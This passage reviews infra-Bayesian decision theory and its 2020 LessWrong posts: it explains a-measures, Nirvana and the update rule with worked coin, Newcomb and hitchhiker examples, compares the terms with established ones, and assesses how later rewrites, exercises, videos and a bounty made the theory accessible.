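A reader asked why a-measures would not be enough, since a later condition requires the members that determine the guarantees to be a-measures anyway. In REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" gives the pair ((0, 0.5), 0.25), which is worth at most 0.75 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The pair ((0, 0), 0.75) is worth 0.75 whatever the payoffs, so adding it to the set would not change any guarantee. To get from the first pair to the second, we must add ((0, −0.5), 0.5), which has negative mass. Adding an a-measure can never reduce the amounts in *m*, so it could not produce the second pair.

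Appel made the same point in general terms in his reply. He thought a version with a-measures alone might be possible, but it would need a slightly different form of the main duality theorem and another way of rescaling, which he and Kosoy had not fully worked out. They had changed their minds about three times on which kind of completion to use. In the introduction, they compare negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

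The coin example needs a-measures and the worst-case expectation. It does not need sa-measures, upper completion, or a closed or convex set, because none of these changes a guarantee. They matter for theorems about all infradistributions at once. Someone who wants to know why the theory goes beyond credal sets could skip them, but the definition of an infradistribution doesn't make that clear. It requires a set of sa-measures to be non-empty, closed, convex and upper complete, and adds conditions on the set's continuity, its scale and the signs of its minimal points (the members that determine the guarantees).

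The duality theorem offers a much plainer description. It shows that an infradistribution is equivalent to a rule *h* that assigns a guaranteed value to every payoff function. Raising payoffs must never lower the value, and the values for constant payoffs of 0 and 1 must be 0 and 1. The rule must also be continuous in a suitable sense and concave, meaning that a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values. After the rescaling, the rule for an agent that says "heads" in the coin example is

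$$h(f) = \min\big(f(\text{win}) + 0.5,\ f(\text{lose})\big)$$

The reader who never found out what an inframeasure is "in words" could have been told that it is a rule for calculating how much any set of payoffs is guaranteed to be worth. An infradistribution is an inframeasure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which the rule is linear.

### A dictionary of the 2020 terms

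The definitions in the first technical post are numbered up to 15, but Appel withdrew one, leaving 14. A list of notation with 30 entries precedes them. Some symbols have two meanings. In one place *g* is a map between two spaces, and in another it is the payoffs on the branch that did not happen. λ is both the scale of an a-measure and the standard sign for an unnamed function, with the remark "Context distinguishes." Diffractor and Vanessa had warned in the introduction that readers would have to load "a tower of novel concepts" into their heads.

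Not all of the concepts are new. This table covers the main ones.

| Term in the 2020 posts | Nearest established term | What differs | New object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Only the extra members that upper completion adds | No |
| Expectation with respect to a set | Lower expectation | Adds *b* before taking the minimum | Partly |
| a-measure | Finite measure plus a constant | The constant records value from branches that did not occur | Partly |
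| sa-measure | Signed measure plus a constant | The constant must cover the negative part | Partly, as a device for proofs |
| Upper completion | Upward closure of a set in an ordered space | Sa-measures define the order | No |
| Infradistribution | Nonlinear expectation | A particular list of conditions, together with an update rule | Partly |
| Infrakernel | Markov kernel, a map from inputs to probability distributions | The outputs are infradistributions | Partly, as a direct analogue |
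| Belief function | Map from policies to sets of outcome distributions | The sets contain sa-measures | Yes, but the name was already in use |
| Murphy | The adversary, or "Nature", in game theory | Nothing | No |
| Nirvana | None | A very high reward for proving a predictor wrong | Yes |

Appel and Kosoy claim less originality than their vocabulary suggests. They say that some of their early theorems are elementary and that someone has probably proved them elsewhere in greater generality. They also mention earlier work on imprecise probability and Shige Peng's book on nonlinear expectations, both of which they found after developing the ideas independently. They probably coined some terms because they didn't know the objects already had names. They do claim the connection to reinforcement learning and the extra information in *b* as innovations, though Gilboa and Schmeidler already had an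 equivalent update rule.

A new name for an old object, such as "crisp infradistribution" for a credal set, makes related work harder to find. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses credal sets to model data whose distribution varies, and derives error bounds both with and without realizability. A reader who knows the term "credal set" can find such work and connect it with infra-Bayesianism, but searching for "crisp infradistribution" is unlikely to lead there. Names modelled on existing terms are easier to defend, because anyone who has met a Markov kernel can guess roughly what an infrakernel is.

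"Belief function" is the worst choice of term because it already has another meaning. In Dempster–Shafer theory, another well-known alternative to ordinary probability, a belief function assigns degrees of support to events. Appel and Kosoy use it for a map from each policy to the set of results the agent might face under that policy.

There is a good reason to introduce the map from policies to possible results. Suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1, whatever the agent does. In a third, action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 to outcome 1. Whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves like one of the first two, so adding it changes nothing the agent could observe or plan for. Adding it would change a list of environments, but the map stays the same.

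Familiar words such as "product" can also mislead. In ordinary probability, the product of two distributions describes two independent draws, and their order doesn't matter, but for infradistributions it does. Suppose one coin is fair, the agent knows nothing about the other, and a bet pays 1 if they match. If the fair coin comes first in the product, the worst case for the unknown coin can depend on how the fair one landed, so the bet is worth 0. If the unknown coin comes first, the fair coin matches it half the time whatever it shows, so the bet is worth 0.5.

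The name "Murphy" led one commenter to imagine an actual agent, a hostile superintelligence with limited energy, and to worry that an infra-Bayesian agent would burn fuel to keep Murphy from using it. The author who replied told the commenter to write down the equations instead of reasoning about Murphy verbally, because Murphy is "a personification of an equation" (the minimum in the formula for expectation). Verbal descriptions of Murphy do hide real differences. "Murphy picks the bias of the coin" could mean that Murphy picks it once at the start or again before every toss, and these correspond to different sets of distributions. In the first case an agent can learn to predict the coin, but in the second its past observations are useless.

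### The changes of notation since 2020

A note at the top of the introduction now advises newcomers to read Gelb's series instead, partly because the 2020 posts use "obsolete notation". The words "credal", "crisp", "supra" and "fuzzy" appear in no title on LessWrong's index before August 2025, although commenters were using "crisp" by 2021. By December 2025, Gelb had used each word in at least one title.

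Some of the changes restore standard terms. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses "credal set" where the older posts use "crisp infradistribution". "Crisp" is still used as an adjective, in its usual sense from fuzzy set theory, where a crisp set is an ordinary set that a thing either belongs to or doesn't. Belief functions are now called "laws", which at least avoids confusion with the belief functions of Dempster-Shafer theory.

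Other changes reuse old symbols. □*X* means the set of all infradistributions over *X* in the 2020 posts, but the set of credal sets over *X* in Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025). Gelb's series also measures loss instead of reward, so the worst case is now a maximum, and an expectation sign with a set beneath it now means the greatest value instead of the least. A reader who moves between the old posts and the new ones has to keep checking which convention applies.

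For cases beyond credal sets, Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses a different basic object, the supracontribution. A contribution is like a probability distribution except that its amounts may add up to less than 1. A supracontribution is a set of contributions that is closed and convex, contains the contribution that is zero everywhere, and is downward closed, meaning that if a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one. This definition uses no signed measures and no separate *b*. Kosoy's 2021 post on physicalism called essentially the same object a homogeneous ultracontribution.

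The missing probability serves the same purpose as Nirvana. In one of Gelb's examples, a blackmailer who can predict the agent writes only in certain circumstances. Suppose the blackmailer has predicted a refusal, but the agent would pay. 99% of the time, no letter comes. In the other 1%, a letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction. The 2020 approach would then give the agent an enormous reward. Gelb instead removes the 1% of probability, so the contribution adds up to 0.99. The removed part adds no loss, so a search for the greatest loss does not favour it. One of the theory's founders later wrote, in a review of the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics.

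Contributions translate easily into the older pairs. If loss is 1 minus reward, a contribution that adds up to 0.99 corresponds to an a-measure with the same amounts and *b* = 0.01. Here *b* always equals the missing probability, so it doesn't have to be written down. Downward closure replaces upper completion, because reducing an amount in the contribution increases *b* by the same amount.

Shah was told that a general infradistribution is a property a distribution can have to some degree. Gelb uses the new vocabulary to define that degree as the largest number *p* between 0 and 1 for which the distribution, multiplied by *p*, belongs to the supracontribution. For a credal set, the degree can only be 0 or 1. Unfortunately, the 2020 posts also use the term "fuzzy set", but for an observation that different outcomes produce with different probabilities.

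This simpler object can represent less, however. After the coin lands heads, the agent that would have said "tails" on tails gets a pair from COPY whose amounts total 0.5 and whose *b* is 0.5. These add up to 1, so the pair translates into a contribution. REVERSE HEADS gives a total of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.25, which add up to 0.75, and no rescaling makes both pairs fit at once. The agent would have lost half the reward on tails in REVERSE HEADS, and a contribution cannot record a loss from a branch that did not occur. Gelb's examples avoid this problem by comparing whole policies from the start. A reader still needs the 2020 pairs to follow the coin example through its update. The note that calls their notation obsolete also says that the old posts contain some results not covered anywhere else.

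## How the work was laid out and where it appeared

The August 2020 material on LessWrong consists of three main posts and five posts of proofs. LessWrong's estimated reading times add up to 82 minutes for the main posts and 153 minutes for the proof posts, so proofs make up about two thirds of the reading. All the posts except the introduction went up within thirteen minutes of one another.

| Main text | Reading time | Comments | Proofs in separate posts |
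|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, August 2020 | 14 min | 62 | None |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory", August 2020 | 29 min | 20 | 40 min, two posts |
| *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, August 2020 | 39 min | 7 | 113 min, three posts |
| "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", November 2021 | 42 min | 24 | 46 min, two posts |
| Gelb's five posts, 2025 | 79 min | 13 | 24 min, four posts |

Gelb's main text is almost as long as the 2020 batch's, but the proofs take 24 minutes to read instead of 153. Gelb's series works with simpler objects, so there is probably less to prove.

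These reading times are a poor guide to how long anyone needs, and are more useful for comparing the lengths of similar texts. The forum presumably calculates them from length, without allowing for the mathematics. The second technical post, on belief functions, has 33 numbered definitions. A reader who finished it in 39 minutes would have about 70 seconds for each definition and no time for the theorems. Diffractor and Vanessa warned in their introduction that the sequence has "the math textbook issue" and that nobody can read it in one sitting.

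Comment counts are even weaker evidence that readers dropped out. The main posts drew 62, 20 and 7 comments in order, but the totals include the authors' replies, and people can discuss an introduction without meaning to read further. Some questions about the technical posts probably went to Discord, a chat service where the authors invited readers to a group read-through. The counts also miss people who never started reading. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), his second interview with her, Filan said that many people seemed to be putting off the posts because they looked "a bit mathy".

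None of the five proof posts has any comments. Gelb's four proof posts and the two on physicalism have none either, so the lack of comments is less informative about these five in particular.

### Statements, reasons and proofs in different places

The posts explain what their mathematics is for. The introduction sets out three requirements. Updating should leave the agent in agreement with its earlier plans, two hypotheses that never behave differently should count as one, and the theory should cover environments that respond to the agent's policy. Appel returns to these requirements in the technical posts, and he follows most conditions in a definition with a paragraph on what they mean.

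One of the best of these paragraphs explains a condition called Hausdorff continuity with an example in which an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The condition allows an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, because a change of plan for round one million affects nothing until shortly before that round. It forbids an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box forever, because a change of plan for the distant future would then alter what happens today. A reader can understand the condition from this example without the formula, which involves distances between sets.

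Mathematical papers also often move long proofs to an appendix, and some of the infra-Bayesian proofs are very long. One theorem states that a hypothesis is fully determined by its part concerning plans that stop after a finite time, and equally by its part concerning complete plans. To prove it, Appel has to check almost a dozen conditions for one direction and then all of them again for the other. Few people would want that in the middle of a first reading. He told readers that the proofs for this post were "inessential" to read and "quite difficult".

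Some of the conditions are there because a proof needs them. Appel requires a uniform bound on the *b* terms so that, in his words, "some proofs work out". Hausdorff continuity has an intuitive meaning, but it is also needed to show that a best policy exists. In the first technical post, Appel introduces a continuity condition and says he cannot motivate it yet. To learn what would go wrong without such a condition, a reader has to find where a proof uses it, in a post they were advised to skip. This may be why Shimi could not say exactly where the theory needed one of the conditions for an infradistribution.

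An appendix would cause some of the same trouble, but a reader can search a single document for every use of a condition. Searching across the posts is harder. Each technical post restarts its numbering, so there are two Theorem 1s and two Proposition 1s. The proofs also depend on one another across posts. In *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, Appel uses Lemma 24 for the last step of an argument about updating. Judging by the titles, the lemmas are in Section 2.1.

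That proof post also explains the update in words, but the main post has a similar explanation, so readers who skip the proofs miss little about how the update works. They are more likely to miss why the definitions have the conditions they do.

Readers also lost track of where the definitions were going. The first commenter on the post about belief functions thanked the authors for a "heroic write-up" but found it hard to navigate without a sense of what the definitions were for. The commenter asked whether they were all meant for settings where the true environment is not among the hypotheses. They were, and the first paragraph of the introduction says so. The post gives little other help early on, since 28 of its 33 definitions come before the heading "Decision Theory", where the main results about decisions begin. One author replied that much of the formal overhead, in this post in particular,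 would probably become more elegant as the work went on.

Some of the technical overhead came from a choice about Nirvana, the reward an agent receives for proving a predictor wrong. This reward can be either infinite or the ordinary maximum of 1 at every step from then on. Appel thought the second version was cleaner and closer to learning theory, but the infinite version covers more decision problems. He presented only the infinite version because the post was already long, and he mentions at least four more times that the other would be tidier. With infinite rewards, for instance, a measure must never give Nirvana a negative amount, because the expected reward could then be minus infinity. And combining several hypotheses that use Nirvana into a prior requires removing Nirvana, combining the hypotheses, and then putting it back.

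Readers therefore had to learn machinery that the authors already found unsatisfactory. The reference list at the top of the post did not always help. It adds 31 entries to the previous post's 30 and includes NF, for "Nirvana-free", but not N, for Nirvana. One reader who reached Definition 20 asked what N was, then remembered that it came from Definition 1.

### The shortage of worked examples

The coin example in the introduction is the only numerical example in the three main posts of an agent making an observation and then deciding what to do. The first technical post defines the update in its general form but never works through one with numbers. Appel illustrates part of the rescaling by shifting expected utilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 down to 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and he explains Markov kernels using household income and house size. He also sets two short exercises without solutions.

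The second technical post describes one case in some detail, a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. Omega puts $100 in the box if it predicts that the player will take only that box on seeing it full. A second box always holds $1. A policy specifies what the player does if the transparent box is full and what the player does if it is empty, so there are four policies.

Appel represents this with the Nirvana trick, using one environment for each policy Omega might predict. The trick fails here if Omega is supposed to be perfect.

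| Player's policy | Payoff if Omega is always right | Worst case over the set of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $100 | $0 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | $100 | $1 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | $0 | $0 |
| Always take both | $1 | $1 |

In the second row, Omega wrongly predicts that the player always takes both boxes, so it leaves the transparent box empty. The player sees the empty box, takes both as planned, and gets $1. Omega's mistake was about what the player would do with a full box. The player never sees a full box, so they cannot expose the mistake and reach Nirvana. A policy that should earn $100 therefore looks no better than always taking both.

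If Omega has some small chance of error, the player has some chance of seeing the full box, and an infinite reward is enough to rule out the false prediction. For a perfect Omega, Appel gives the situation an infinitely small chance instead of none, and his "surmeasures" record this. The example is useful because it shows why the post needs another kind of measure. But the amounts are scattered through several paragraphs, the reader has to work out some of the worst cases, and nobody in the example updates on anything.

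Appel says the theory handles several other standard puzzles, including Newcomb's problem and blackmail by a predictor, but he shows no calculations for them. He says only that the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between five dollars and ten, "falls immediately". He also admits that the survey is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has the right description of each problem, when the interesting question is whether the agent could learn one.

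The reader who had asked where the definitions were heading also asked for a worked example of an update, with a concrete prior and observation, or for a good toy problem. They suggested using noisy measurements to track a train on a straight track, with three bell curves as candidate distributions for its position, and asked whether the theory updates a measure for each curve. The person who replied was unsure what the question meant, but explained that the infra-Bayesian update differs from updating every distribution in a set, and that updating a credal set generally produces something more complicated than a credal set. The reply included no example or toy problem.

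The reader's guess was closer than the reply suggests, because the theory does process each member of the set separately. Apart from the value carried forward in *b*, the main difference from Bayes' rule is that the theory rescales every member by the same factor, while a Bayesian would rescale each distribution by its own factor. The reply could also have cited the coin example, which has both a concrete prior and an observation.

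A fuller calculation appears in a comment under the first technical post. A reader had got stuck trying to apply the update to Parfit's hitchhiker. In this puzzle, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and drives them to the city only if he predicts that they will pay him once they arrive. One of the authors supplied numbers. The driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert is worth 0, surviving and paying is worth 0.4, and surviving without paying is worth 0.5.

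Now suppose the hitchhiker has arrived in the city. The chance of getting there was 0.99 if the driver predicted payment and 0.01 if he predicted refusal. The branch that did not happen adds nothing, because dying is worth 0. *N* is the value of Nirvana, which the hitchhiker gets for contradicting the prediction.

| Choice in the city | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal | Guarantee if *N* = 100 | Guarantee if *N* = 1 |
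|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × *N* | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × *N* | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Paying is better in both cases, but with *N* = 1 the margin is only 0.005. The author warned that slightly different numbers could make the agent choose wrongly. The example clearly shows why Appel tolerated infinite rewards, and it requires only multiplication. It would have been more useful in the post on belief functions, where he made that choice.

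In a comment under the introduction, one author recommended a collection of problems from which readers could reinvent much of the theory, and thought it would teach more than "slogging through the old posts". The author had delayed publishing the problems because nobody had worked through enough of them to show how hard each one was. LessWrong's index dates the first instalment of the problems to September 2022, two years after the main posts.

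### Publishing on a forum

The sequence began as a plan for one short post gathering Kosoy's scattered notes on an earlier idea. The mathematics did not quite work, and the project grew when Kosoy found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases. After five months, she and Appel published what they had, including a conjecture with a proof sketch, an outline of unwritten posts, and an invitation for anyone with the right skills to help. Publishing in a journal would have taken considerably longer. It would also have made it harder for a reader stuck on the hitchhiker problem to get a page of calculations in reply from Kosoy or Appel.

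Diffractor and Vanessa thank Alex Mennen for feedback that made the text "much more comprehensible than it would otherwise be", and two others for help with editing. But none of these people had a referee's power to require changes before publication, and once the work was online, the authors could leave problems uncorrected.

Some of the uncorrected errors are trivial, such as a missing apostrophe that a commenter pointed out, but others can confuse a reader. In the first technical post, Appel withdrew Definition 1 because he had found a better notion of closeness between measures than the distance given by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. The second post still bases a definition on "the usual KR-metric", so someone who reads the posts in order meets the abbreviation without having seen a definition. Appel also complained that editing was slow, which gave him another reason not to make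 corrections.

A referee from economics might also have recognised Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule and asked for a comparison, which would have given economists a familiar starting point. Kosoy acknowledged the overlap to Filan in 2022 and added that Gilboa and Schmeidler had described the rule through rankings of policies, without the sets of a-measures or the equivalent functions that she and Appel use.

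Later results are spread over still more posts. The three that continue the sequence, from December 2020 to April 2021, have estimated reading times of 61, 33 and 63 minutes, almost twice the total for the first three. When the hitchhiker's calculation led to a further question about Nirvana, the author replied that another post explained why a reward of 1 was preferable to an infinite one, but hedged with "I think" when naming the post. A newcomer would probably have more trouble finding the explanation.

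Kosoy told Filan that she moves back and forth between turning an informal problem into mathematics and solving the mathematics. If the results make no sense for the original problem, she revises her assumptions, and she sometimes finds a better way to think about it through the mathematics. Posts written during this process will contain definitions that their authors soon want to change. Appel and Kosoy chose to share the work at that stage, which suited potential collaborators better than people who wanted a settled account.

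Kosoy said that she starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, then tries to remove them one by one. The 2020 posts go in nearly the opposite direction. After the introduction, they start with signed measures over arbitrary compact metric spaces, and agents with finitely many actions and observations appear only in the next post. That order makes sense for authors who have just found a general theory that contains their earlier ideas, but a newcomer would probably have found Kosoy's stated order easier.

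LessWrong has a review process in which members write assessments of a past year's posts and vote on them. The index lists two reviews of the introduction and none of either technical post. Two comments under the introduction appear to be those reviews. One is by an author, who still endorsed the post but thought they could now explain many of the later posts better from scratch. The other is by the reader who called the sequence a favourite without understanding it. This reader found it "tricky to understand", added "I'm bad at it!", and hoped that "brave souls" would digest it for everyone else. Both reviewers acknowledge the clarity problem, but neither review led to a rewrite of the posts. An academic referee who could not follow a submission would normally ask for changes or decline to judge it.

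The founders' two academic papers address a different readership, as their titles show. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* appeared on LessWrong in 2024 as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits", and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* was announced on the forum in 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". A specialist in learning theory may well search for "imprecise", "robust" or "regret bounds", but has no reason to search for "infra-Bayesian".

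The 2025 paper also builds on an established method and improves on an earlier bound, so a specialist can see what it adds before learning anything about infra-Bayesianism. The two papers follow Kosoy's order of work, from bandits to a much wider class of problems.

Both papers use only credal sets and so need no explanation of sa-measures, upper completion or Nirvana, which makes it hard to say how much of this improvement came from the change of venue. Gelb's series appeared on the same forum, unrefereed and with its proofs in separate posts, and the founders now send newcomers to it, so a forum post can evidently be a good introduction if its author sets out to write one.

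## What happened when others explained it again

Several people have tried to write a better introduction, beginning with Shimi in 2021. If readers who gave up on the 2020 posts can follow the same ideas in a rewrite, then the original wording was part of the difficulty. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group of newcomers the originals and another group a rewrite, then setting both the same problems. The evidence is mostly comments under the rewrites, often from people who had already struggled with the originals and may have learned more from them than they realised. Most of the rewrites also leave out part of the theory, so favourable comments may only show that the rest is easier.

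### Simple examples for newcomers

A distillation from May 2022 begins with a world that consists of two bits, which gives four possible worlds. Suppose the true world is (1, 1), but a Bayesian has left it off the list of possibilities. On seeing that the first bit is 1, the Bayesian becomes certain that the world is (1, 0). The distillation then covers sets of distributions, the worst-case rule and Newcomb's problem with very little notation. It introduces an infradistribution as a convex set of probability distributions, which is only a special case, called a credal set.

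One reader wrote that the mathematics had been keeping them away and that infradistributions now felt "really intuitive", a bit like interval probabilities. That is a fair description of a credal set, but it leaves out the value carried forward, as did the post's definition.

Another reader noticed the gap and asked whether a set of every distribution consistent with the observations would include nearly all distributions. Since some fit the data better than others, the reader also asked whether the agent should weight them and what it would do with the weights. A-measures were invented to answer these questions. The author then introduced them in a reply, adding that the general framework is "genuinely very complicated".

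The same reader thought the treatment of Newcomb's problem was really evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news about the world. The author agreed that the two coincide there but offered counterfactual mugging as a case where they differ. In this problem, Omega flips a coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that the player would pay on tails. After seeing tails, an evidential decision theorist refuses because paying would only lose $100, while an agent that keeps to the best advance plan pays. The difference again comes from a branch that did not happen, so a reader has to understand how the theory treats such branches to see what is distinctive about it.

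*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* has the opposite emphasis. It applies the update equation to one concrete infradistribution, the kind of example that readers of the 2020 posts had asked for. The author found that updates become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that its earlier observations made unlikely. The author was an outsider who had been drawn into the technical posts, so at least one outsider could get the update rule out of them and calculate with it, although the author offers the result only as a "best guess" about what is going on.

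### The exercises and the videos

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is a problem sheet published in September 2022. Appel, as Diffractor, wrote the first version, and Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary during a summer research project. Appel's reason for the sheet was that people cannot learn to use a theory like this one by reading alone.

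The sheet reaches the central objects from a different direction. The 2020 posts start from a-measures, whereas the problems start with ordinary curves. Take a curve that bends downwards, never falls, never rises with a slope of more than 1, and has a height of at least 0 at *x* = 0. An example is

$$h(x) = \min(x,\ 0.3 + 0.4x)$$

which follows the line *x* as far as *x* = 0.5 and the flatter line after that. The solver shows that any such curve is the lower edge of a family of straight lines, each with a slope between 0 and 1 and a height at zero that is not negative. Then the solver replaces the number *x* with a payoff function *f*. The slope of a line turns into a measure *m*, its height at zero turns into *b*, and the lower edge turns into the least value of *m*(*f*) + *b*. The a-measure and the worst-case rule both come out of the exercise, and the solver has not had to accept either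 as a definition.

The comments under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* are some of the best evidence about the rewrites because they contain mathematics that others can check. One person posted solutions to most of the problems, skipping a few parts that looked like repeats, and wrote "That's neat" about finding worst-case selection at the end. Another posted a complete set of solutions on a blog and invited corrections. A third offered a much shorter proof of one step, and a fourth noticed that the definition of a vector space was missing a condition.

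These people evidently already knew how to write proofs. One commenter worried that readers who didn't might get hopelessly stuck or believe they had proved something when they hadn't, and suggested linking to a guide. The sheet covers only the correspondence between sets of a-measures and valuation rules, which is, in the post's words, "a bit distant from much of the later work". More sheets were planned, but someone who has solved every problem on this one still has to learn the update rule and the treatment of predictors elsewhere.

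Parker and Garrod also made a series of beginner videos, which they released three weeks later. They thought that only people with graduate-level mathematics could read the 2020 posts, and that even those people would benefit from a gentle overview first. They reported spending about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mainly by doing the exercises, and about 320 more writing, shooting and editing the videos. Appel mentored the project, and Kosoy checked the later videos for accuracy.

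The first four videos cover background so that viewers don't need to stop and look things up. The makers found that they could not explain infra-Bayesianism well without also explaining Kosoy's wider research programme. As an illustration, they included one of her proposals for aligning an AI, with a warning that parts of it were probably already out of date. They left the technical details to the exercises and the original posts. They thought the videos and the exercises were both necessary, because the exercises alone "can feel like just a big abstract math problem set disconnected from alignment".

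Early commenters thanked them warmly. One expected the video series to become the standard thing to recommend, and another called it "absolutely fantastic" while still looking forward to watching it. None of them described anything they had learned, so the comments show that people wanted an accessible account but are little evidence of whether this one worked.

### Wentworth's bounty

When Abram Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory, a commenter suggested offering a bounty instead. Another replied that they would probably not take on such a long and difficult project for the chance of a prize, especially if one person's subjective judgement decided the winner. A year later, in March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth ran almost exactly that kind of contest.

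*$500 Bounty/Contest* gives a best guess at how the theory works. An agent wants a worst-case guarantee, so it models its environment as containing an adversary who picks the worst value of anything the guarantee has to cover. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and game theorists have long studied such games. The post says that the existing posts express all this in "unnecessarily-abstract" language and rederive a good deal of game theory without mentioning it. It asks for a translation of the main definitions and results, without the measure theory, that explains what each theorem means and whether game theorists already had an equivalent.

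Wentworth wrote three paragraphs of translation as a sample. In the formula for the best policy, "max" is the agent's move and "min" is the adversary's. He explained convexity by saying that the adversary can randomise. If the adversary has two coins, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with 0.6, it can produce any chance in between by choosing between them at random, so the set of chances the agent may face is the whole interval. This helps readers who know a little game theory see the reason for convexity, which otherwise looks like a technicality.

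Entrants had until the end of April to publish a post on LessWrong. The sample counted as an entry, so Wentworth would pay nobody unless someone improved on it. An explanation of why the theory is not such a game could also win money, in case he was wrong. He acknowledged that $500 was probably too little for the work. Other people pledged $200, $500, $200 and $80, which brought the pool to $1,480. That was far below the $50,000 or more that one reader of Demski's advertisement had suggested.

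One contributor became doubtful before the contest was over. They had heard from someone who had looked closely at the theory that it "might not be that insightful anyway", and now expected it to reduce to game theory. They left their money in the pool. The opinion was second-hand and came without reasons. Another commenter reported Kosoy as saying that the game-theoretic view basically works, but she evidently didn't see that as a reason to drop the theory. The doubt still affects how to read the contest, because a completely successful translation might have convinced some readers that there was less to learn than they had thought.

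Wentworth announced the result on 9 May. No entry had done exactly what he asked, but he awarded 75% of the prize money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical explanation posted on 26 April, two months after Matolcsi's mostly critical review. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction written in significantly different conceptual terms from the original. It gave him a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and doesn't do, and roughly why. Its main shortcoming was that it used no mathematics, and so didn't connect the concepts to the mathematics of the theory.

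Matolcsi called the adversary Murphy, as the 2020 posts do, and described a hypothesis as a law that Murphy has to obey. His account of convexity differs from Wentworth's. Suppose the law allows Murphy only the two coins. Whatever the agent has at stake, one of the two is at least as bad for it as any coin with a bias between theirs. Allowing those coins therefore changes nothing, and it is simplest to include them from the start. The two explanations are compatible, and each takes only a sentence or two of ordinary language.

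Readers of the winning post sensibly asked whether the theory could be computed in practice and whether a clever bookmaker could exploit an infra-Bayesian agent through a chain of bets. Matolcsi answered that he had no idea about the first, but that it probably wasn't very tractable. He was fairly sure that the agent was safe from the bookmaker, because it plans for the long run and may decline both sides of a bet. Another reader asked whether a "maximally paranoid" agent would do worse than a Bayesian when nobody is trying to harm it. This is a good question, but "maximally paranoid" is too strong, since the agent still averages across hypotheses. The memorable image of Murphy seems to have stayed with the reader better than the averaging did.

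The contest produced a clear account of the ideas, but nobody supplied the translation. It is therefore weak evidence for Wentworth's charge that the abstraction is needless. If the translation were as straightforward as his sample suggests, we might expect someone to have finished it for over a thousand dollars. But five weeks is short, and few people knew the theory well enough to try; Matolcsi had studied it with Kosoy for months.

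Wentworth had also encountered the theory before he read Matolcsi's post. He is thanked for contributing to the 2022 videos, so by then he had been around explanations of it for at least half a year. That exposure may partly explain why he understood the theory better after reading the post.

### Lorxus changes the notation

*Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a rewrite by a forum member called Lorxus, comes closest to testing the effect of the notation alone. It appeared in August 2023, three months after the contest closed. Lorxus blamed the difficulty on philosophical tangles, dense mathematics, and notation that was often "unclear, unintuitive, or just plain lacking". Lorxus dropped most of that notation but kept most of the mathematics, told readers that not knowing the old notation was an advantage, and promised a dictionary between the old terms and the new ones. The PDF runs to 28 pages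 and about 12,000 words, and Lorxus described it as the kind of first draft that might have been a minimal entry for the bounty.

This post was written for readers who knew some simple decision theory, basic topology and linear algebra, and a little measure theory. New notation does not help a reader who lacks this background. The reader who got lost soon after the definition of an open set was replying to this post, and could follow neither it nor the 2020 sequence. They asked whether there was a better way to learn the subject than studying topology and measure theory, or fields of similar size, in full generality.

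Even the list of prerequisites needed explaining, and the explanation given was wrong. Lorxus had written that readers were well prepared if they knew why "no reasonable σ-algebra can encompass the full power set". A σ-algebra is the collection of sets to which a measure assigns a size, and the remark means that some sets on the number line cannot consistently have one. When a reader asked for an explanation, the person who replied sorted the numbers between 0 and 1 into groups whose members differ by fractions, and argued that no size would work for these groups. But size zero works, because each group is countable and the rule for adding up sizes does not apply to uncountably many groups. The standard proof picks one number from each group and considers the set of those picks. After someone questioned the counting, the person who had replied admitted they had probably mixed up two versions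 of the proof. A reader can follow the coin example, including its a-measures, without knowing any of this.

Another commenter thought that few people would start a long mathematical paper without knowing what the theory promised, and asked for a one-page pitch. One reader then wrote most of it in a comment. Their example was a person who would bet on rain at odds of 9 to 1 and would stake 3 to win 1 on no rain, but would take neither side at any odds in between. This person is at least 10% confident of rain and at least 75% confident of no rain, and has no opinion on whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. The numbers are right, and the comment correctly explains why a reasoner inside the world cannot have a perfect model of it. But it doesn't cover updating or learning, so it would work equally well as an introduction to imprecise probability. The reader said they could "sort of" produce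 such a pitch already, or they probably wouldn't have been interested, so the PDF may have contributed little.

No commenter under the post says they gave up on the 2020 sequence and then got through Lorxus's version, though at least one person read it closely enough to correct a definition near the beginning. A later comment points anyone who finds the PDF too hard or too technical to an easier companion piece, so Lorxus's version also needed a simpler one. Someone who asked for an explanation in very plain words was told that this might no longer make sense because the foundations had "been changed a bunch", so explanations written while the theory is still developing may have to be redone.

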